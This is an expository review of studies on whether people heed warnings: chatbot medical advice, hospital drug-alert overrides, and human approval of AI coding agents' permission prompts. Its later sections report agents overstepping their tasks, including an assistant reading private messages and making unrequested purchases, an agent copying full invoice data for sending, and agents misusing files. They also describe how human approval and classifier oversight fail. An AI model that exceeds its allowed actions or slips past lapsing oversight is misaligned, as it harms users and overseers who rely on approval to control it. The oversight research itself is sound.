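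| A relevant condition appears in | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The first loss came mostly from what people told the chatbot. The researchers read 30 conversations, and in 16 of them the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information. In seven of these, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in response to a question from the model. Doctors normally ask about such details because patients often don't know which symptoms matter.

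The models also made mistakes with the information they had. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar messages. One conversation ended with advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other with advice to seek emergency care. The first person could have understood and followed the advice perfectly and still been in danger.

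The second and larger loss happened after the chatbot named a relevant condition. Models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants then listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant. If they had picked suggestions at random, about 34% would have been relevant, so they could hardly tell good suggestions from bad ones. Some of the loss may also be due to the format, because participants who read several names may have written down only the one they remembered best.

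This analysis tracks the conditions through the conversation but not the referrals. A participant who wrongly chose to stay at home may not have been advised to go to hospital, or may have misunderstood or disagreed with that advice. To distinguish these cases, researchers could check what level of care the chatbot recommended in each conversation, and ask participants what it had told them to do before asking what they would do.

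The choices were also hypothetical, as in most of this research. According to *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* (2026), studies of whether people follow medical advice from or involving AI have mostly measured intentions rather than whether people sought care. A frightened person with a real headache might read the chatbot's answer more carefully than a paid participant, or might stop reading at the first reassuring line.

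### Newer models, but no newer users

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so all three models are now more than two years old. Current models have more medical knowledge, and their questions may be better. But as of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with newer models and members of the public. Newer studies have tested the models without users, and the results depend heavily on the method.

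*CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a study of ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for medical questions. The chatbot recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. If these rates held in ordinary use, users would have good reason to doubt its referrals. Following its advice could lead someone to see a doctor unnecessarily or wait too long in an emergency.

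Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, object that this study used an exam-style format, in which the chatbot had to choose one of four letters and could not ask questions. They gave 17 scenarios to five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and found that the models' choices of care were 6.4 percentage points more accurate when the messages were written as a patient might write them. But a researcher writing such a message knows which symptoms to include, unlike the participants who left them out of their first messages.

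In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026), GPT-5.5 gave the best answers of three models to questions about breathing problems, but all three recommended too little care in some high-risk cases. This study didn't include lay users either.

Simulated patients are cheap and a developer can rerun them with every new model, but they behaved differently from real people when Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient in the same ten scenarios. The simulated patients chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, much better than the real participants. They were also too consistent, with all ten choosing the right level of care or all ten choosing the wrong one in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario. Their success at naming a relevant condition in each scenario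 was unrelated to that of real people, so a developer who used them to find confusing advice would probably have fixed the wrong conversations.

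## What can be learned from alerts that doctors override?

Few developers can find out whether someone heeded a chatbot's warning, let alone whether it helped. Hospitals can learn more because their prescribing software logs each alert and the doctor's response, and the patient's record shows what happened afterwards. Studies of these logs most often report how many alerts fired and how many of them doctors overrode, meaning they dismissed the alert and went ahead with the prescription. The override rate is easy to calculate, but researchers can learn little from it about whether doctors understood an alert or were right to dismiss it.

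### What an override records

When a doctor orders a drug on a computer, the software checks the order against a set of rules and the patient's record. It may find an allergy, an interaction with another drug, or a dose too high for the patient's kidneys. An interruptive alert then stops the doctor until they respond, sometimes by giving a reason for going ahead, while a passive alert requires no response.

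Doctors override most alerts about drug interactions. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated an average override rate of 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. Rates of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, so an override rate of about 80% doesn't show how often doctors are right to dismiss an alert.

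The reasons doctors give for overriding an alert aren't enough to tell whether they understood it. The most common reasons in these studies were similar to "Will monitor", which could mean that the doctor has arranged weekly blood tests or has clicked the first acceptable option.

Even the count of overrides can be badly wrong. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) examined passive alerts in the emergency department of a hospital in Seoul, comparing patients' records with a sample of 200 alerts logged as overridden and 182 logged as heeded. In at least 155 of the 182 "heeded" cases, the doctor had gone ahead despite the alert, typically by deleting the order and prescribing the same drug again within 48 hours. Some of these doctors may have had a good reason, such as a new test result, but all of them were logged as following the alert.

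After this correction, the override rate in the sample was 92.9%. Park and colleagues chose 20 medication alerts because doctors often overrode them, so this rate isn't an estimate for the whole department.

### Judging whether an override was right

The same override rate can mean opposite things for different kinds of alert. AHRQ PSNet (2019), a US government site on patient safety, describes a study of more than 150,000 drug-allergy alerts. Doctors overrode 77% of those for outpatients, and independent reviewers judged more than 96% of the overrides they examined to be appropriate. An override may be appropriate when, for example, a patient's record lists an allergy to a drug that they have since taken without trouble.

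Doctors' overrides of kidney alerts were appropriate far less often than their overrides of allergy alerts. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, a 2014 study by Nanji and colleagues that the National Academy of Medicine summarises, analysed 157,483 alerts of many types. Doctors overrode 78% of the kidney alerts, but reviewers considered only 12% of those overrides appropriate, according to HealthExec's *Study: Providers override half of CDS alerts*. That is about 69 inappropriate overrides per 100 kidney alerts, compared with about three per 100 allergy alerts. A hospital that ranked its alerts by override rate would not see this difference.

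To judge whether a doctor responded appropriately to an alert, reviewers need criteria and enough information to apply them. In the Seoul study, a physician, a pharmacist and a nurse first agreed on criteria for each type of alert, based on published research and patients' records. Each then separately looked up details such as the patient's weight and laboratory results, and decided whether the alert was relevant to the patient and whether the doctor's response was appropriate. They settled disagreements by discussion. The table shows their verdicts, except for six cases in which they could not judge the response.

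| | Doctor changed the order | Doctor went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| The alert was relevant | 13 | 15 |
| The alert was not relevant | 8 | 340 |

Park and colleagues report that 92.4% of responses were appropriate, but doctors overrode 15 of the 28 relevant alerts. The overall figure is high because only 7.3% of the 382 alerts were relevant, so overriding was nearly always right. A doctor who overrode every alert without reading it would have responded appropriately 92.7% of the time, slightly more often than the doctors in the study did.

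The real doctors, though, changed the order much more often after relevant alerts (46%) than after irrelevant ones (about 2%). From the log alone, their responses would seem unrelated to whether an alert was relevant, because relevant alerts made up 7% of those listed as overridden and 7.7% of those listed as heeded.

The reviewers' verdicts are uncertain. Researchers measure agreement between reviewers with kappa, which is 0 if the reviewers agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. In Seoul, kappa was 0.47 for whether an alert was relevant and 0.28 for whether the doctor's response was appropriate, though reviewers in some other studies have agreed much more closely. Small errors matter more when inappropriate overrides are rare. If the reviewers had wrongly judged one in 20 of the 340 justified overrides to be inappropriate, they would have counted 32 inappropriate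 overrides instead of 15.

Reviewers can disagree about whether an override was justified because the record leaves out what the doctor knew. For example, after a drug interaction alert, the patient may have mentioned that they were about to stop taking one of the drugs, and a passive alert doesn't require the doctor to write that down. Reviewers may also differ over how much risk is acceptable, or judge the decision by what happened later. Discussing the case gives reviewers a single verdict, but they still lack the facts missing from the record.

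Studies also differ in which overrides they review. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined drug-interaction alerts in primary care. The researchers reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates and judged 68.2% of the 496 appropriate. This is weak evidence about clinicians who override less often. The hospitals had already screened out many unimportant alerts, which may help explain why clinicians accepted 40% of those that remained. The inappropriate overrides exposed patients to risks such as a dangerous fall in blood pressure, but that does not mean the patients were injured.

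### A diagnosis without a definition

People often attribute high override rates to alert fatigue, a decline in appropriate responses caused by alerts that are too numerous or irrelevant. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, looked for studies that had set criteria for identifying alert fatigue. They searched by reviewing systematic reviews, which they assumed would contain standard definitions.

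Of the 22 reviews that qualified, one gave an operational definition of alert fatigue, and it used the number of alerts as a proxy. Ten reported override rates, but only three reported how many overrides were appropriate or inappropriate. Some of the original studies may have contained better measures that the reviews left out.

Some research still confuses overriding alerts with alert fatigue. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) includes elevated override rates in its definition of alert fatigue. By that definition, the doctors who correctly dismissed allergy alerts had alert fatigue. By contrast, *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) treats an override as an action with many possible causes, including a duplicate message or a known exception.

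Ray and colleagues suggest comparing override rates across types of alert. A doctor who is too tired of alerts to read them should dismiss all types at similar rates. If the rates differ, the doctor is presumably telling the types apart, so inappropriate overrides may come from underestimating a particular risk or from a badly designed alert. Making alerts more specific, so that fewer fire, could help with fatigue. But if doctors underestimate the risk of a particular interaction, showing them how severe it is may be better, and removing alerts could cause them to miss real dangers.

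This comparison is a useful first step, but it can mislead. If 10% of allergy alerts and 10% of dose alerts are relevant, a careful doctor would override about 90% of each, just as an exhausted one might. Different rates don't rule out fatigue either, since a doctor may have stopped reading the most common type of alert while still paying attention to the rest. To distinguish these cases, researchers need to know how many alerts of each type were relevant and whether doctors heeded the relevant ones.

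Ray and colleagues illustrate their argument with Nanji's study, in which they say drug-interaction alerts had the most inappropriate overrides but not the highest override rate. This is hard to reconcile with the National Academy of Medicine's summary, in which kidney alerts had the lowest rate of appropriate overrides. Still, Nanji's figures show that override rates alone can't identify the alerts doctors handle worst.

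Ray and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue as a statistically significant, sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an established baseline, after allowing for other influences. The fall must be sustained because a temporary one might reflect a busy winter or new staff. They call the proposal hypothetical and say researchers still need to test it, for example by checking whether such falls follow increases in the number of alerts or in doctors' mental load.

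The proposal is better than an override rate because it separates good overrides from bad ones and requires evidence of change. But it could miss even complete fatigue if researchers calculate a single rate for all alerts. If the doctors in Seoul had overridden every alert without reading it, their rate of appropriate responses would have risen from 92.4% to 92.7%, while the share of relevant alerts they heeded would have fallen from 46% to zero. Researchers should track responses to relevant alerts separately. They also need a baseline from before fatigue began, which may not exist if a hospital has had thousands of alerts a day for years.

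### Too much work or too much repetition?

Alert fatigue could develop in at least two ways. Doctors may be overloaded, with too much information and too little time to pick out the alerts that matter. They may also become desensitised, responding less and less to an alert because they have seen it so often. Overload is a reason to show fewer uninformative alerts, while desensitisation might be a reason to change an alert's appearance or retire old alerts.

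Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested both explanations in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, using records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. The records covered three and a half years and included 1.27 million reminders, such as prompts to offer a vaccine, and about 326,000 drug alerts.

Clinicians were less likely to accept reminders when they received more of them per visit and when more of those were repeats, meaning that the same clinician had already seen the reminder for the same patient that year. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower rate of acceptance, and each rise of five percentage points in the share of repeats with a 10% lower rate. Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders. Repeats made up about a quarter of a typical clinician's reminders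 and nearly a third of their drug alerts.

Ancker and colleagues interpret this as overload from complex work and uninformative alerts, rather than from the amount of work. However, clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, which simple overload doesn't explain. This may be because their patients differed in ways the researchers could not measure.

The effect of repeats may also have little to do with fatigue. If a patient has refused a flu vaccine, the doctor has no reason to respond differently when the reminder reappears. Clinicians who overrode a reminder the first time overrode later repeats 87.9% of the time, compared with 51.9% for those who had accepted it. This could be habit or a doctor standing by a sensible decision. The researchers couldn't tell which, because they had no reviews of whether individual overrides were appropriate.

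The study tested for desensitisation by following reminders that were introduced while it was running. Only six had enough data. Acceptance of one, a flu vaccine reminder, peaked early and then fell, but later in the season more patients would have had the vaccine elsewhere. The other five showed no clear decline. This is weak evidence against desensitisation because there were so few reminders, and because clinicians who already received more than 4,000 reminders a year may have been tired of them before the new ones arrived. Drug alerts couldn't provide a better test, since clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them and the rate had almost no room to fall.

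Other evidence is mixed. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. But *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* found no such trend over five years of alerts about patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. The override rate was 40% in 2020, between 34% and 38% in the next three years, and 40% again in 2024. It varied much more by specialty, from 4% in emergency medicine to 57% in rheumatology. Doctors also overrode alerts less often for patients with the more severe form of the genetic trait (30% versus 39%), so they seem to have paid some attention to the content.

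### What doctors say that logs can't show

Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia and found that they used "fatigue" for several experiences. Some had stopped noticing alerts. Others recognised an alert from its title or layout and cancelled it without reading the rest, or assumed it was irrelevant because earlier alerts of that type had been. A few did read the alerts and found it tiring to work out what to do.

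A log would record an override in most of these cases, but the remedies differ. A more prominent alert might help a doctor who hadn't noticed it, while one who struggles to interpret alerts needs clearer wording. Many of the doctors who dismissed alerts at a glance thought they could recognise the unimportant ones quickly and accurately, and did not feel fatigued. An interview can't establish whether they were right.

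The speed of a response is just as ambiguous. Some doctors said that an alert they had dismissed quickly was still useful because it prompted them to consider something. Suppose an alert about bleeding reminds a doctor to book a blood test, but the doctor keeps the order. The log would record a two-second override even though the alert made the patient safer.

The interviews also cast doubt on the reasons doctors enter for overriding alerts. One participant had received no instruction on how to respond and said, "you just choose something that makes sense." Another recalled selecting "advice ignored" as a more junior doctor without really understanding why. If a developer asks users to choose from a list of reasons for dismissing a warning, some of the answers will be equally arbitrary.

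Newton and colleagues found that some doctors reported less fatigue from useless alerts because they had stopped relying on them. Staff who had given up on a hospital's alerts could therefore give it a good score on a fatigue questionnaire. Doctors' self-reports also leave out alerts they never noticed, and a sample of 20 volunteers can't show how common each experience is. Researchers would learn more by interviewing doctors about particular alerts soon after the log recorded a response.

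### When doctors heed the alert

The simplest way to reduce overrides is to make them difficult, but fewer overrides need not mean that doctors understand the alerts better. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) reports on a hospital with three levels of alert. Reminders stopped 0.99% of the prescriptions they concerned, warnings stopped 54.2% and mandatory alerts stopped 96.9%. The levels covered different problems, so how hard the alerts were to override may not explain the whole difference, but a gap this large is unlikely to reflect how well doctors understood the messages.

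A randomised trial from 2010 shows what can go wrong. Warfarin prevents blood clots, and taking it with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole makes bleeding much more likely. In *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe how their team assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals to two groups. In one group, clinicians who ordered either drug for a patient already on the other got an alert that blocked the order. They could get past it by phoning the pharmacy or by stating that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. In the other group, a pharmacist phoned the clinician about the risk, as pharmacists already did.

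The trial's main measure was whether clinicians refrained from reordering the drug within ten minutes. They did so after 57% of the blocked orders, compared with 13.5% in the other group. The effect was greatest in the first three months and then declined. This fits desensitisation, though clinicians may also have learned to get round the alert.

The researchers also found that four of the 52 patients whose treatment had triggered the alert had gone without a drug they needed. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and one critically ill patient never received it as a preventive treatment. Two went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three. Their records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, but the hospital's ethics board considered the danger serious enough to end the trial early. The board had at first questioned whether it was ethical to deny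 the alert to half of the clinicians.

The main measure would presumably have counted these four patients as successes, since a delay of a day or more means nobody reordered the drug within ten minutes. Strom and Schinnar add that the trial did not establish whether the alert did more good than harm. To find out, someone would have had to review what happened to the patients who received both drugs.

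An alert can also be accurate and change care without helping patients. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tested an alert for a sudden loss of kidney function, which doctors often miss because it causes no obvious symptoms. The trial included 6,030 patients at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. For half of them, an alert appeared when a clinician opened the patient's record. For the others, the software recorded a "silent" alert that nobody saw, so the researchers could compare patients who had met the same criteria.

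Clinicians noticed the alerts and acted on them, though the changes were small. They added the condition to the problem list for 70.0% of patients with alerts and 63.0% of those without, and ordered intravenous fluids for 38.4% and 34.8%. But 21.3% of patients with alerts and 20.9% of those without got worse, needed dialysis or died within 14 days. The confidence interval for the alerts' effect on this risk ranges from a reduction of about 7% to an increase of 13%.

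Among the 765 patients at the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of those with alerts died within 14 days, compared with 8.6% of those without. At the four teaching hospitals, the death rate was slightly lower with alerts, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Wilson and colleagues had planned to compare hospitals, but they grouped them by teaching status only after seeing the results, and they say it would be premature to attribute the difference in deaths to that status. Chance seems an unlikely explanation but remains possible. The researchers also examined extra fluids, the kind of clinician who saw the alert and the number of other alerts, but none explained the difference. They suggest that alerts may have distracted staff from more important care or put pressure on them to act when nothing was needed.

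Later evidence is less alarming, though it doesn't show that alerts save lives. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients. Alerts were not associated with fewer deaths, but they were associated with a lower risk of the injury getting worse. Results seem to depend on study design. According to *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (2024), seven of ten non-randomised studies reported better patient outcomes, while the three earlier randomised trials were less favourable. Hospitals that introduce alerts may improve in other ways at the same time, and only randomisation reliably separates those improvements from the effect of the alert.

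One reason for the disappointing trials may be that no treatment reliably stops this kind of kidney injury. A doctor can understand, believe and follow the alert and still have little to offer the patient. Drug interaction alerts recommend a specific action, but their benefits are no better established. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* found only eight eligible controlled studies published from 1990 through 2024.

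### Using these measures on AI signals

Some hospital methods can be used with AI without any expert judgement. The silent alert is probably the most valuable. A developer could have a chatbot decide when to display a notice, display it in a random half of those cases, and compare what users do next. This would measure the notice's effect on behaviour, which a count of dismissals can't do. To find out whether the notice helps, the developer also needs to observe an outcome, such as whether a program written by a coding agent later fails. But in the case of the father's question about a painkiller, the developer never learns what dose the child received.

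Researchers should be careful about assuming which group is at risk. Wilson's team did not ask patients for consent, partly because everyone expected an alert to be harmless, but the possible harm appeared in the alert group.

Developers can also easily count how many times a user has already seen the same message about the same kind of task, and check whether responses fall as that number grows. They can do the same for AI agents' requests for permission. A drop in responses there would suggest approval fatigue, although it could also be reasonable, as with repeated reminders.

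The Seoul study suggests following users beyond their first response to a warning, because that response alone can be misleading. Doctors in the study deleted an order and then prescribed the drug again. Similarly, someone who cancels an agent's command after a warning may enter it by hand five minutes later, and someone who dismisses a chatbot's warning may open an official website an hour later.

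Other measures, including the rate of inappropriate overrides and the fatigue measure that Ray and colleagues propose, need a standard of correctness. For some AI tasks, this standard is easier to find than in medicine. A tester can check whether a warning was justified by looking up a visa rule or running a program. Whether the user was right to ignore the warning also depends on the stakes and the effort of checking.

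Experts may not agree on which answers are wrong when the advice is about a career or a family dispute. In Seoul, three clinicians with laboratory results and full medical records still often disagreed about whether a colleague had responded appropriately. Someone reviewing a chatbot conversation usually has only the text, and can't see what the user already knew or did afterwards. In these cases, developers could report each reviewer's verdicts separately instead of a single agreed rate. If one reviewer considers 5% of dismissals inappropriate and another 40%, developers can learn almost nothing from a three-point fall after a redesign.

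## Do people who approve an AI agent's actions notice the dangerous ones?

A hospital alert appears because software has found a possible problem with an order, but an AI agent usually asks for permission because that type of action needs approval, whether or not anything is wrong. A coding agent that has to ask before running any command will ask before running a harmless test and before deleting a folder. The programmer has to spot the rare dangerous request without help, often after approving dozens of harmless ones.

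### What a permission prompt shows

The most detailed data come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent could by default read and search files freely, but had to ask before changing a file or running a command.

Commands are harder to judge than edits. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) points out that a request to edit a file contains the edit itself, but a shell command (a text instruction to the operating system) can start code that does not appear in the request. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, give the example of a request to run a project's set-up script. The command is two words long, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. Long commands can be just as hard to judge. In one real approval prompt they reproduce, a dense line of code checks that a file exists, edits it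 and prints the result, but its only effect on the user's files is to replace one word.

To judge a request, a person needs to know what the action would change or send, whether it belongs to the task they set, and whether they could undo it. Judging this can require knowing about earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent copies the full invoice data into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The final request looks normal because the recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary.

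### What a 97% approval rate means

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent asks them to approve, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic concludes that many users click through permission prompts by reflex.

People who approve an AI agent's actions may well notice the dangerous ones, but their approval rate alone can't show whether they do. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous. A perfect overseer would approve 99.9% of requests, so someone who approves 97% is rejecting at least 29 harmless ones. That person might read every request carefully, catch the dangerous one, and also turn down clumsy commands. Someone who rejected 30 requests at random would have the same approval rate but only a 3% chance of stopping the dangerous one.

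The figure for plans shows that users don't accept everything the agent proposes. But people can reject a plan because they want something done differently, and agents probably propose unwanted plans far more often than dangerous commands. Comparing the two rates has the same weakness as comparing override rates for different hospital alerts, because nobody knows how many of each deserved rejection.

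The 97% also leaves out actions that users have let the agent take without asking. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point switched prompts off or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off. New users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users do so more often, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

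Some of these users may be overseeing the agent in other ways. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that developers also set limits in advance, plan the work with the agent, watch it as it runs and review the results afterwards. A programmer who approves an edit without reading it may catch a mistake in that final review, but the review can't retrieve a password the agent has already sent to someone.

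### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic tested attention more directly. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed. Anthropic also ran the commands through auto mode, in which a classifier (here, a language model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous) decides in place of the user.

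Testers blocked 143 (13.6%) of the dangerous commands, and the classifier blocked 937 (89.0%). Anthropic's figures for the disagreements are enough to complete the table.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The 95% confidence interval for the testers' score is 11.6% to 15.8%, so chance can't explain why it is so low. But the result could be very different for other dangerous commands or under other working conditions.

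Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Unless Anthropic randomized when the dangerous command appeared, the testers who saw it after 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest from the start.

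The hit rate of 13.6% also doesn't show how well testers could tell dangerous commands from harmless ones. Calculating that ability, d′, requires their false-alarm rate as well, which Anthropic does not report. Borrowing the 3% rejection rate from ordinary use gives

d′ = z(0.136) − z(0.03) = −1.10 + 1.88 ≈ 0.8

This would mean that testers were poor at recognising danger and very reluctant to stop anything. The figure is only an illustration, because the people and the prompts were different. d′ would be about 1.5 with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, and about 0.2 with a rate of 10%.

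The decline over a session is ambiguous for the same reason. If testers rejected 3% of harmless commands throughout, their d′ fell from about 0.9 to 0.2, so they had nearly stopped telling dangerous commands from harmless ones. If that rate fell from 3% early on to 0.5% later, their d′ stayed at about 0.9, and they had only become more reluctant to stop a command.

The test may have made people seem less careful than they are at work. Testers were not working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a folder had been deleted. They may reasonably have assumed that nothing in a test environment needed protecting. In other respects the test was easier than real work. Anthropic chose commands that were clearly dangerous, and a command that replaces another at random should look out of place. A real agent's mistake usually arises from the task and looks more plausible.

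Anthropic also sells Claude Code and used the experiment to support making auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans from August 14, 2026. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe, but points out that the classifier would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. The experiment is good evidence that people can approve an obviously dangerous command when it appears among many others, but much weaker evidence of how often programmers do so on their own computers.

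### Not reading, not understanding or not minding

A tester who approved the dangerous command may not have read it, may have read it without understanding it, or may have understood it and not minded. Anthropic recorded only the decision, so its experiment doesn't show which of these happened. It would have helped to ask testers immediately afterwards what the command would do. Other studies provide some evidence for each explanation.

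Many people say they don't read permission requests carefully. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default (people could choose more than one answer). A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee, who had worried about permissions at first, said "I stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests.

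About 77% of people in the survey also said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. If the testers had behaved like this, they should have caught more than one dangerous command in seven. They may have cared less than people do at work, or people may overestimate how carefully they check. Someone who skims also has to notice that a request is unusual before deciding to read it properly.

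Reviewing an agent's code carefully does not seem to make developers more careful about approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference that was not statistically significant.

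Knowing about the risks does not seem to be enough to make people review actions closely. Of the developers who had heard of security or privacy problems involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This casts doubt on whether another general notice about the dangers of agents would make people read what they approve, though it does not mean that hearing about problems makes them careless.

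Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, and found that the user's review of the agent's actions contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, a prompt had not shown what the command would do, and a few reports involved both. So in most of the 105 cases, the user never saw a request they could have misjudged. We can't tell from these counts how often uninformative prompts cause damage, since people rarely publish a report about a dangerous command they stopped.

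People can also miss errors in an agent's work after examining it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code contained an error that the automatic checks did not detect, and participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of these 71 errors and missed the other 43. In 34 of the 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five.

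Skill seemed to matter. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden errors and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though each group had only six or seven people. Participants also spent nearly twice as long on tasks where they fixed the error, but some of that time presumably went into fixing it. The tasks involved finished code, which takes longer to judge than most permission requests. Still, the results show that an overseer who feels sure may be no safer than one who has doubts.

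The third explanation, that people don't mind the actions, is easy to overlook because researchers decide which actions count as wrong. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people who did not work in software supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of emails, travel and payments. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks the user had set and seven went beyond them. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and about 6% of the necessary ones. This gives a d′ of about 1.8, with the false-alarm rate taken from the same people.

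Yet 88% of this group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, though nobody had asked it to. Most of them probably thought the call was useful. They approved the other six overreaching actions, such as reading private messages or buying access to an airport lounge, only 32% of the time. Counting approvals of the call as failures of attention makes people look less watchful than they were.

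People also have less reason to worry about an agent's actions in a safe environment. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82% said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Anthropic's testers were working in one, so some of them may have been following a rule that works well in their ordinary jobs, which is to grant permission more readily when the environment is safe.

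### Asking less often

If people stop reading prompts because there are too many, the obvious remedy is to show fewer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking for approval more often can make a system less safe, because the extra requests use up attention that people will need for the dangerous one. Anthropic's figures for early and late prompts are consistent with this. However, it also matters which prompts are removed and who chooses them.

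Yan let 35 people set rules before the imaginary day began. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but people with rules blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach than people who were asked about every action.

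Overreaching actions went ahead mostly because people approved them when asked, not because the rules were too permissive. People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the action came up. They then approved 133 of the 199 overreaching actions they were asked about. Another 15 went ahead automatically under "allow" rules. For private information, choosing "never" would have stopped two overreaching actions and no necessary ones, but 23 of the 35 people chose "ask".

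Some of the high approval rate may be due to selection, since people who had chosen "never" did not see those prompts. Selection can't explain all of it, because 60% of all overreaching actions went ahead in the rules group, compared with 40% in the group that approved each action. Perhaps setting a rule made people feel they had already been careful. Yan did not test this, and people felt about equally in control in every group. The groups were also small, and Yan recruited some people for the rules group after random assignment ended, though the result was similar without them.

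Software could instead learn from a user's past approvals. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness or a deadline rather than what the user wants. A system that learned from the approvals Anthropic's testers gave late in a session would treat almost any action as acceptable to them.

Another approach is to ask only about actions that nobody can undo. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user reviews them all at once, and asks during the work only about access to sensitive files. On 112 routine tasks, it needed fewer interruptions than the usual prompts. Their results don't show how well people would find a dangerous change in the final review. People might miss one, since programmers missed hidden errors in finished code.

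### Making requests easier to judge

Hossain and colleagues tested whether better information helps people notice dangerous requests. They divided 80 unpaid volunteers among four versions of a permission prompt. Each person judged 12 requests, six harmless and six dangerous, and answered questions that tested whether they understood the requests. The table adds d′, calculated from each group's combined results.

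| What the prompt showed | Dangerous requests stopped | Harmless requests rejected | d′ | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.45 | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
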